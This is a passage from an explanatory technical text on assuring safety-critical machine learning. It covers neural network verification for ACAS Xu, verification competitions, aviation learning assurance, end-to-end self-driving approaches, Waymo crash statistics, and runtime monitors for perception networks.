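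An engineer wants to prove that the command is at least 0.7 whenever the urgency x is between 1 and 3. The quickest method calculates the range of possible values one layer at a time. Here, h₁ is between 1 and 3 and h₂ is between 0 and 2. The lowest output that these ranges allow is 1 − 1.1 × 2 = −1.2, which is below 0.7, so the answer is "unknown". The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the value of h₁ at x = 1 with the value of h₂ at x = 3.

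A more careful method tracks the formulas. Both units are on throughout this range, so y = x − 1.1(x − 1) = 1.1 − 0.1x. The lowest value is 0.8, at x = 3, so the property is proved for every score between 1 and 3. If the engineer had asked for at least 0.9, the method would have returned "violated", with x = 3 as the counterexample. This network eases off the brakes slightly as a collision gets closer. A programmer would not write that on purpose, and a tester who tried only scores up to 2 could easily miss it.

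Over the full range from 0 to 3, h₂ is off below 1 and on above it, so the tool must split the problem into two cases. Each further undecided unit can double the number of cases, and 300 of them could give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method avoids this growth in the worst case.

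Their tool, also called Reluplex, puts off splitting units into two cases. It treats the network as linear equations and searches for a counterexample, letting some ReLUs temporarily hold wrong values and repairing them as it goes. It splits units only occasionally and can ignore many of them altogether. Newer tools usually compute bounds from linear formulas, much as in the careful method above, and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. They also run many cases at once on graphics processors.

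### ACAS Xu and its lookup table

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Engineers had calculated the best advice in advance for a huge grid of situations and stored it in a table.

The table is too big for an aircraft's computer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw output of the calculation takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Cutting the number of entries in the horizontal table by a factor of about 180 still leaves more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Together the networks take up about 3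 megabytes (*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, 2020).

Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. The system chooses a network according to its previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height. These networks are unusually well suited to verification because their inputs are few and have physical meanings. The table also gives the intended answer for every situation on its grid, and nobody can supply such a table for a pedestrian detector.

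Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks. For example, the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs don't change the advice. These proofs cover every input in the stated ranges, which no number of test flights could do.

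### Near-collisions in closed loop

Each of those properties concerns a single piece of advice. In flight, the system gives new advice every second, and each turn changes the situation it assesses next. Bak and Tran (2022) checked this closed loop of network and aircraft in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

Bak and Tran started from the near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. They divided these into about 1.27 million small groups and worked backwards from each, one second at a time, to find the earlier positions and advice that could have led to it. If a path went back to a point where the intruder was still beyond the system's range of about 60,000 feet, an ordinary encounter could end in a near-collision. To keep the search finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to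 the networks.

Bak and Tran assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed instantly, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. Even under these favorable conditions, the search usually found a failure in less than a minute. When they replayed failures on the original networks, without rounding, the two aircraft still came too close. In one case, the system's own aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network ordered a turn that took it back. In another, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the near-collision, as the angle to the intruder passed from −180° to 180°, which are the same direction.

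Random simulation was much worse than the backward search at finding these cases. When the aircraft started at different heights, simulation produced an average of 0.07 near-collisions per 1.5 million encounters, or about one in 21 million. In the near-collisions from 150 million such encounters, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one in which it flew at 964 feet per second. These results strongly support formal methods, but they are also a reason for caution about the earlier proofs, which were correct and did not rule out any of these failures.

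Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe, under the same assumptions, in a narrower operational domain where the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the system is unsafe.

The network's poor imitation of the table may not explain every failure. In one case a fast intruder came within range, the network commanded a turn at once, and the slower aircraft still couldn't get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest giving the system a longer range, so even a perfect copy of the table might have failed.

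### Using the network only where it matches the table

Engineers have also built a hybrid that reproduces the table's advice exactly. Before the flight, they compare the network's advice with the table's and store the table's entry wherever the two differ or agreement can't be proved. In flight, the system checks this small store first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. Christensen and colleagues call the design a safety net.

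An earlier version for ACAS Xu divided a simplified set of situations, with fixed speeds and both aircraft at the same height, into 304,000 boxes. Verification tools checked whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. The two best networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time, and the stored corrections took up at most 162 kilobytes.

Christensen and colleagues ran networks on every grid point in the tables of two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X. The best designs matched at least 97% of the table entries. For horizontal manoeuvres, the network and its corrections together were almost a thousand times smaller than the table. But this check covers only the grid points, and a real aircraft's measurements usually fall between them. The full-scale tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in this study.

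The hybrid is the most convincing example of an assured network, because the system relies on the network only where someone has checked its answers. But the check guarantees only that the advice agrees with the table, so if the table orders a turn too late, the hybrid will too. The method also needs a table of right answers. Collision avoidance has one, although it is too big to carry on board, but there could never be a table of every possible street scene.

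### How large a network the tools can handle

An annual competition called VNN-COMP compares verification tools on a shared set of problems. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 25 groups of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 results are in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, which lists 13 tools and 30 groups of problems. The networks vary enormously in size:

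| Network | Parameters | Numbers in each input |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (each network) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Estimators of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The main track had 3,373 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The success rate on a new network may differ, because the people who submit the problems choose them and their time limits to make a useful contest. The tools also can't necessarily verify a network in general just because it appears in the table. VGGNet16 had only 18 problems, and some of them allowed just one pixel to change.

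Networks trained specifically to be easier to verify give a better idea of the difficulty. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, one such network labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly. The tool could prove for only 66.0% of the test images that the answer stayed correct when every colour value could shift by up to 2 steps out of 255, a change few people would notice. Another network, trained to tolerate shifts of up to 8 steps, labelled 57.2% correctly, and the tool could prove that 35.5% stayed correct under shifts of that size. This training allows more proofs but makes networks much less accurate.

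The verification tools are software too, and they make mistakes. The competition organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. On the main track, α,β-CROWN had one result marked as incorrect, while the fourth-placed tool had 94. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, had none. Many of the proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds numbers as it runs the network, which can change the result when an input is very close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually output proofs that can be checked.

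In its report on the field at the end of 2024, the National Academies committee judged verification methods to be "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. The 2026 competition gives little reason to revise that judgment. Many of its image problems still use small pictures, and its vision transformers are tiny versions that label only about 60% of their test images correctly. The committee did not consider it feasible to scale up existing methods enough to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the very large general-purpose models that include language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still reports severe difficulties with both scale and specification.

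### Learning assurance in aviation

Because proofs have limits, aviation authorities also want evidence about how a team made its model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this learning assurance. It plays roughly the same role for a learned model as DO-178C does for written code. It focuses largely on the data because, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, data determine most of a learned component's behaviour.

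Christensen and colleagues summarise EASA's concept paper, which extends the V-model of development into a W by adding stages for training the model, assuring the learning process and verifying the result. The developer must show that the model is stable throughout its operational domain, including under rare combinations of conditions. They must also give a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the model can be expected to perform on new inputs than on the data used to build it. EASA doesn't accept statistical testing alone for this. Christensen and colleagues describe the paper as initial guidance for future certification.

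The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Their committee began work in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on a draft in August 2025, and slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026 the standard was still a draft, which developers could follow but not yet comply with as a published standard. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), are due in mid-2027.

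Some developers have already tried to assure the learned model itself. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes an industrial object detector whose developers followed part of the draft process. They defined the operational domain of the whole system, derived the detector's domain from it, and designed the data set to match. They then chose a model that met their requirements for accuracy, memory and speed. According to Christensen and colleagues, developers have shown that learned components can fit conventional assurance processes up to level C for selected uses, such as reading runway signs. Levels A and B, where failures are most dangerous, need methods specific to AI.

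Learning assurance, like code review, doesn't yield a failure rate. But reviewers can read finished code to see whether the process that produced it worked, and they can't do that with a learned model.

### The National Academies' findings

The National Academies committee looked at vehicles, robots, medical systems and power grids as well as aircraft. It found that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and called for a new engineering discipline that draws on both. It also found that current learned components do not meet safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. The committee wants developers to redesign these components so that they keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operational domain.

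Its research agenda includes better tools for specifying training data, benchmarks that reflect the severity of different errors, and ways to detect when a network has learned a coincidence in its data. It also includes verification methods that scale better and new approaches that don't depend on scaling.

Reliable uncertainty estimates may be the most useful tool for assuring the learned model itself. With them, the model would have to be extremely accurate only when its estimated uncertainty was low, and the rest of the system could slow down or use other sensors in the remaining cases. One method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. But developers have to calibrate it for the conditions the system will meet in service, and recognising unfamiliar inputs during operation is a separate problem.

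The committee doesn't expect research to produce a perfect component. It advises engineers to design systems that tolerate errors, for example by adding radar and lidar (laser ranging) for when the camera network fails. So its report supports work on better models, but not relying on the model alone.

### Comparing 97% with one in a billion

The report illustrates the gap with two figures. The best image classifier labels 97.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while a safety-critical system commonly needs an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which the report expresses as 99.9999999% accuracy. The 97.0% figure is old, from a 2019 paper. The bigger problem, as noted earlier, is that the units differ, since the 97.0% is per image and a target of 10⁻⁹ normally applies to a system over time.

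If a car's camera takes ten images a second and the network gets 3% of them wrong, it gets 1,080 images wrong an hour. If every wrong image caused a dangerous failure, the system's failure rate would be about a trillion times its target.

But perhaps the car is in danger only if the network is wrong for a whole second, or ten images in a row. Errors in successive images are far from independent, so we can't find the probability of ten in a row by multiplying the error rate for single images. Doing so would give 0.03¹⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which at 36,000 images an hour is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ failures per hour. That would put the failure rate of an ordinary image classifier almost fifty times below the target.

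The 97% figure is therefore little evidence of whether a system can meet the target. Developers need to know how often, per hour in the operational domain, the network makes a dangerous mistake that lasts long enough to cause an accident. Many ImageNet errors, such as mistaking a fox squirrel for a similar animal, would make no difference to a car. Still, the committee's conclusion that existing machine-learning methods can't close the gap on their own doesn't depend on the comparison, because testing can't demonstrate a rate near 10⁻⁹ and verification tools can't yet prove much about large perception networks.

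### Properties that nobody can write down

A proof covers only the property that someone has stated, and faster tools would not remove this main limit. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can write "close and on a collision course" as ranges of distances, angles and speeds. The inputs to a camera network are pixels, and nobody can write down which grids of pixels show a pedestrian. A specification that did this would itself be a hand-written pedestrian detector, so there would be much less need for the network.

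Engineers therefore tend to prove only robustness to small pixel changes, one labelled photograph at a time. Such proofs are useful against an attacker who tampers with images. But rain changes a street scene in ways that small, separate pixel changes don't describe, and according to the National Academies report, changes like those from rain are more relevant to most applications. A proof about one photograph of an adult also doesn't apply to a photograph of a child.

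Researchers can describe larger changes by attaching a generator, a second network that draws images from a few numbers. One problem in VNN-COMP joins a generator to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. A tool can then check a range of positions and scenes at once.

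Such a proof holds only for images that the generator can produce. If the generator learned only from morning photographs, the proof may not cover afternoon shadows. Cofer's team deliberately made the same omission when training its taxiing network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires developers to demonstrate that the formal model behind a proof is valid. For a generator, that means using data and testing to show that it can produce every kind of scene the aircraft will encounter.

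## The case for end-to-end learning backed by operating experience

Nobody can write down which grids of pixels show a pedestrian, and the companies that favour end-to-end learning think much of good driving is equally hard to write down. They train one model for the whole task and expect its record on the road to show whether it is safe.

### Tesla and Wayve's case against hand-written rules

Tesla started with hand-written rules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, as saying that the company used separate modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". In 2024 Tesla released version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system for customers' cars that a human driver must supervise. One network took over driving on city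 streets, "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code", according to the release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. Fortune (2025) reported that motorway driving kept its hand-written rules until the end of September 2024.

The human values Elluswamy has in mind are small judgments that drivers make all the time. One of his examples, in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, is a puddle that a car can either drive through or avoid by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. To make the car go round it, a programmer must write an exception to the rule against crossing the line, then limit that exception for bends, approaching cyclists and puddles too shallow to matter. Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and would rather train on recordings of human drivers, who have already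 made them. But the recordings also show people speeding and rolling through stop signs, so somebody still has to decide which habits the network should learn.

Elluswamy also criticised the interface between the perception and planning modules for losing information, in an October 2025 talk titled *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. In a conventional design, the perception module might pass on only a pedestrian's type, position and speed. If the pedestrian is looking at a phone, that information doesn't reach the planning module, because the description has no place for it.

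With end-to-end training, engineers don't have to choose what the description contains. The algorithm compares the path the network proposed with the path a good driver took, then works backwards to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the difference. If knowing where the pedestrian was looking would have improved the path, training adjusts the early layers to pass that information on. Even Tesla's main rival, Alphabet's Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, accepts this point. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that driving has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer".

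Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, bases part of its case on driving in new places. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told a podcast by the chip designer Arm that he doesn't picture future cars staying inside a fixed, mapped zone and obeying "hand-coded rules". Wayve sells its software to several carmakers, and in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* Kendall explains that the company can't afford to build a separate network for each application, so it wants one large model that adapts quickly to each.

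Nobody can review such a model line by line, but people are also allowed to drive without anyone inspecting how their brains work. Licensing authorities give each driver a short test and then rely on the record of crashes and offences, which a large fleet builds up much faster than any person. However, a short test reveals less about a network than about a person. An examiner can infer a lot from it because a human candidate has ordinary eyesight and common sense, whereas a network could pass the same test and later fail in ways that no person would.

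### What the companies run today

"End-to-end" describes how a company trains a network and leaves its structure open, as Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has pointed out. Waymo also trains its driving model end to end. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model has three parts:

- A fast encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and a set of learned features.
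- A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lane itself is clear.
- A decoder takes the output of both and produces the car's path.

Training uses errors in the path to adjust the whole model, so the learned features can carry information that no engineer thought to include. Engineers can compare the list of objects with the real scene.

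A separate validation layer in the car then checks each path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this design choice "non-negotiable", because it is hard to understand how a purely end-to-end system makes its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, gave a similar reason in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate".

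The layer does the job of a run-time monitor, but it may be much harder to verify than a monitor made of a few lines of arithmetic. It tests paths against physical limits and traffic laws, but Waymo calls it "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. The driving model also produces some of the signals used to validate its own paths. In these two posts, Waymo doesn't disclose how much of the layer is learned, how often it rejects a path, or what the car does next.

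Nvidia has described something closer to a Simplex system. At the CES trade show in January 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a car that runs an end-to-end model called Alpamayo alongside an older, conventional driving program. A safety evaluator selects which of the two controls the car. The safety argument therefore depends heavily on the evaluator, and Huang gave no figures for how often it selects correctly.

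Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, also restricts its learned models, and it relies on redundant sensing. An investors' forum post, *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"* (2025), quotes the company as wanting the models "embedded within a well-engineered architecture", and concludes that Mobileye has kept its modules but rebuilt some of them with end-to-end learning. This evidence is second-hand and gives little detail on how the current checks work.

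Tesla uses only cameras, without radar, lidar or detailed maps, and runs robotaxis in Austin with no safety driver, according to the speaker profile published with Elluswamy's June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). Published accounts of his explanations describe no separate component that can veto the network, though Tesla may have one. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details of what it does. Understanding AI suspects that both companies play down the modular parts of their systems for marketing reasons, and that their systems differ less from Waymo's than either side admits.

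### Replay, simulation and staged release

Engineers often start testing a new version of driving software by replaying recorded drives. They feed it the original sensor data and compare its decisions with what the car or a human driver did. This works well for perception, because a pedestrian in the recording stays in the same place whatever the software decides, but it works badly once the new version does something different from what was done on the recorded drive.

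Suppose the recorded car was going 15 m/s with another car 15 metres behind it, and the new version brakes hard for a cyclist that the old version passed. In the replay, the car behind follows its recorded path and drives through the test car. A real driver would have reacted, perhaps in time to avoid a collision, but the recording can't show that reaction.

In closed-loop simulation, the other road users respond to what the test car does. The result depends on whether they respond as real people would, so companies increasingly use learned models in the simulators too. Tesla has a neural simulator that generates the camera images that would follow each action. Waymo uses its simulator to test its driving model and to train it by reinforcement learning.

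Waymo also uses a learned model, the Critic, to find mistakes in real and simulated driving. When the Critic flags a mistake on the road, Waymo generates a better response, trains the driving model on it, and tests the new version in simulation. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". But the company builds the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. If that model represents wheelchair users poorly, the car may handle them badly, the simulator may rarely produce realistic ones, and the Critic may fail to detect the mistakes. Human reviewers, riders' complaints and real crashes provide outside checks, though a crash may injure someone before Waymo finds the problem.

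The last stage is to release the software gradually. IoT Insider reports that Wayve began carrying Uber passengers in London with a licensed driver supervising. Waymo requires each new version to pass its safety framework before deployment and has published the criteria it uses (Waymo, 2025). Waymo believes that simulation and supervised driving can't reproduce everything a car encounters when it drives alone. This is a good argument for operating experience, but it also means that the public will be present when the car first encounters some of those situations.

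### Crash rates for driverless cars

Waymo has published the largest operating record. Its safety data page lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crash rates with the rates of police-reported crashes for human-driven cars in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

The main independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from an earlier period, 2021 to 2024. The approximate crash counts in the table are calculated from the published rates and reductions.

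| Outcome | Analysis | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash a person would typically report to police | IIHS | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60–76% |
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These intervals come from a standard calculation for counts of rare events and treat the human rate as exactly known. They account for chance but not for an unfair comparison, which is the larger worry when one company chooses the benchmark and analyses its own results. However, Waymo publishes its data for others to check, and its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers.

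Raw crash counts would be misleading. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but they include very light contacts that human drivers rarely report. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. IIHS kept only the crashes it judged a reasonable person would have reported, which were 22% of 736 crashes across several companies.

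Waymo makes the opposite correction for injury crashes. It assumes police never hear about 32% of those involving human drivers, so it divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, but it leaves a case as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. Three more serious-injury cases would double its count to six, but the reduction would still be about 90%.

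The San Francisco results deserve more caution. IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and outcomes. However, Waymo weights its human benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. Its benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 for Phoenix. The adjustment is reasonable, but much of the claimed benefit in San Francisco may depend on its accuracy.

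Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, which made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. IIHS figures reported by Smart Cities Dive suggest that other drivers cause many of these rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

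*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) addresses the question without mileage data, by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that file federal reports. If one type of crash falls by more than the average, it should make up a smaller share of the crashes that remain. The comparison supports Waymo's reported reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but it can't show how often any company's cars crash.

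Outsiders cannot calculate that rate for other companies, because American rules require them to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox, but without the mileage it could not tell whether those numbers were good or bad. Waymo has the best results, and it argues against putting a pure end-to-end system on the road. Tesla and Wayve, which make the strongest case for judging a system by its results, have much less evidence to offer.

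### Deaths

Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles needed to establish parity with human drivers if nobody had died.

But at least one person has. According to *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him and drove off. It would be odd to blame Waymo's software, but human crash statistics count such deaths too. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the national average would have no more than one death in 271 million miles about one time in five. With one death on the record, the distance needed to show parity rises to about 435 million miles.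 (The national rate also includes rural roads and motorways, so it is a poor match for city taxis.)

Waymo has also simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that started it, and 82% when it replaced the other vehicle. This is good evidence that the car avoids many fatal mistakes that people make, but the simulations can't reveal new fatal mistakes that only a machine would make, because they only recreate crashes that human drivers had.

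### What a good fleet record supports

The injury figures are strong evidence that Waymo's service as a whole injures fewer people per mile than the current mix of human drivers on the streets where it operates. Aviation-style targets are much stricter. At an average of 25 mph, three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles is about 3 in 10 million hours, almost 300 times the target of one in 10⁹ hours. The comparison is rough, since some of those crashes may have had nothing to do with a fault in the car.

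The figures don't show which part of the service produced the benefit. Some critics quoted by Infobae argue that the comparison includes old cars and distracted drivers, and mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo reasonably replies that emergency braking could explain a reduction of only about one eighth, since by its figures such braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead, and these are about a quarter of all crashes. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven cars and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general.

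That still leaves the lidar, the maps, the learned driving model, the validation layer, the staff who advise cars remotely, and the fact that the car is never drunk as possible explanations for the record. To separate their effects, Waymo would have to run similar fleets with a different component removed from each, which would be irresponsible on public roads. It could instead publish how often the validation layer overrules the driving model and what simulations predict would have happened without the override. Without such data, neither advocates of end-to-end learning nor advocates of monitors can claim the record as proof.

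The record also covers only the operational domain. Waymo's benchmarks are for surface streets in cities with little snow. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and elsewhere to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Millions of safe miles on city streets were little help in judging that risk.

The safety of the next software version is harder still to judge, because Waymo combines the miles from all its versions. Still, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an earlier analysis of 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, close to the 82% that Waymo now reports. A company whose cars have stayed this safe through many updates probably has a good release process. But an average over many versions can hide a bad one, and a faulty update, unlike one person's bad driving habit, can reach thousands of cars at once.

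Recalls show that faults can persist while crash figures look excellent. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. That October the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Austin's school district then reported similar violations. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall in December, but the district reported further violations after the update. Crash statistics include passing a school bus only if the car hits someone, so nobody could have used the injury rate to find the fault or check whether the update had fixed it.

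NHTSA also opened an investigation in October 2025 into about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or entered opposing lanes. FSD had a human supervisor in these cars, so the reports provide little evidence about driverless service. But they are relevant to the argument for replacing rules with data, because "stop at a red light" is one of the easier driving rules to write down.

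Crash data can catch some bad updates quickly. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, as Waymo's does. It should have about 11 such crashes in four weeks, or about 21 if a new version doubled the rate, and the company would probably notice within the month. But Waymo has had only about one serious-injury crash per 90 million miles. With the same fleet, the company would need more than four years to detect a doubling of that rate just as reliably, and it would have changed the software many times by then. Companies can instead track near misses and hard braking, which are far more common, but they then need evidence that a version with fewer near misses will also have fewer serious crashes.

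## Whether a monitor can recognise danger in time

The braking monitor and the F-16's ground-avoidance system both use measurements from trusted instruments, such as speed and position. Sceptics of run-time limits point to hazards that no instrument measures directly, such as a child in the road. A monitor that must recognise a child may itself need a trained network, the same kind of component it was meant to check.

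Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that systems that rely on images are hard to monitor. A conventional monitor can ignore how a learned system works and check the vehicle's state by other means, but they see no straightforward alternative to deep networks in computer vision. Rules about the network's internals don't help much either, because nobody can say what a limit on one neuron's value would mean for safety.

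### Three kinds of monitor

Engineers have tried three main ways to check a perception network while it runs:

- Output monitors check the network's answers against physical limits and against its earlier answers. A pedestrian can't be four metres tall or move ten metres between two images.
- Input monitors check whether an image resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the system stops trusting the network's answer.
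- Comparison monitors check the network against another sensor or model, as the conventional estimators did in Cofer's taxiing system. They work only to the extent that the two don't fail together.

Output monitors are the easiest to verify, but when a network misses a pedestrian completely, they have little evidence of the error, since the output describes an empty road, which is plausible. Input monitors don't have this weakness because they examine the image itself.

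Some monitors examine the network's internal calculations instead. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's guidance covers monitoring the input, the output and the "situation representation", the network's internal description of the scene. The paper proposes a way to monitor the situation representation in a system that helps aircraft land. The monitor checks whether an image has activated the internal features that the network normally relies on for its answer. An image can look normal and produce a confident answer without activating these features, in which case the system should discard the answer.

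### How a distance-based detector works

A common kind of input monitor measures how far a new image lies from the training data. It compares features, which here are the numbers that one of the network's last layers produces for each image. It uses features rather than pixels because two photographs of the same street can differ in almost every pixel.

Suppose there are only two features. Over the training images, feature A averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and feature B averages 10 with a standard deviation of 4. For a new image with features a and b, the detector calculates the distance d:

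d² = ((a − 5) / 1)² + ((b − 10) / 4)²

An image with a = 8 and b = 12 has d² = 9 + 0.25, so its distance is about 3.0. An image with a = 5 and b = 18 has a distance of only 2.0. Its features are further from the averages in raw numbers, but B varies a lot in ordinary images, so a high value of B is less suspicious. With many features that vary together, engineers use the general form, called the Mahalanobis distance:

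d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of features, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ is a table of how the features vary together. If the network sorts images into categories, the detector calculates the distance to each category's average and uses the smallest.

The detector then needs a threshold, which conformal anomaly detection can set. The developers set aside, say, 999 ordinary images that they didn't use for training, and calculate the distance of each. When a new image arrives, the detector counts how many of the 999 are at least as far out, and uses that count, k, to give the image a p-value of (k + 1) / 1,000. To limit false alarms to 1%, the detector flags any image with a p-value of 0.01 or less, which means that k is at most nine.

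If new images come from the same source as the 999, the detector flags at most 1% of them on average, whatever the network is like. At ten images a second, that allows 360 false alarms an hour. But the developers used no unfamiliar images to set the threshold, so they can't use this method to predict how many the detector will catch.

Developers could add examples of the dangers they expect to the data they use to tune a monitor. Dang, Delmas and colleagues tested whether this helps in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024). They applied four kinds of monitor to two networks for each of three image collections, and exposed each monitor to nine threats, including unknown categories, blur and deliberate attacks. The monitors' thresholds worked best when tuned on the same threat that the monitor later faced. When that threat was missing from the tuning data, tuning on ordinary images alone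 generally worked better than adding the other eight threats. Dang and colleagues concluded that developers can't expect a monitor to perform as well against threats they didn't know about as against those they tuned it on, yet unknown threats are the main reason to have such a monitor.

Tuning a monitor's threshold with the F1 score, a popular measure, produced monitors that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 early experiments. Multiplying the share of errors caught by the share of correct answers accepted gives a measure that avoids this, because a monitor that rejects everything accepts no correct answers and scores zero.

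### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

An input monitor makes a system safer only if the network tends to be wrong on unfamiliar images and right on familiar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that networks are often right on unfamiliar images and wrong on familiar ones.

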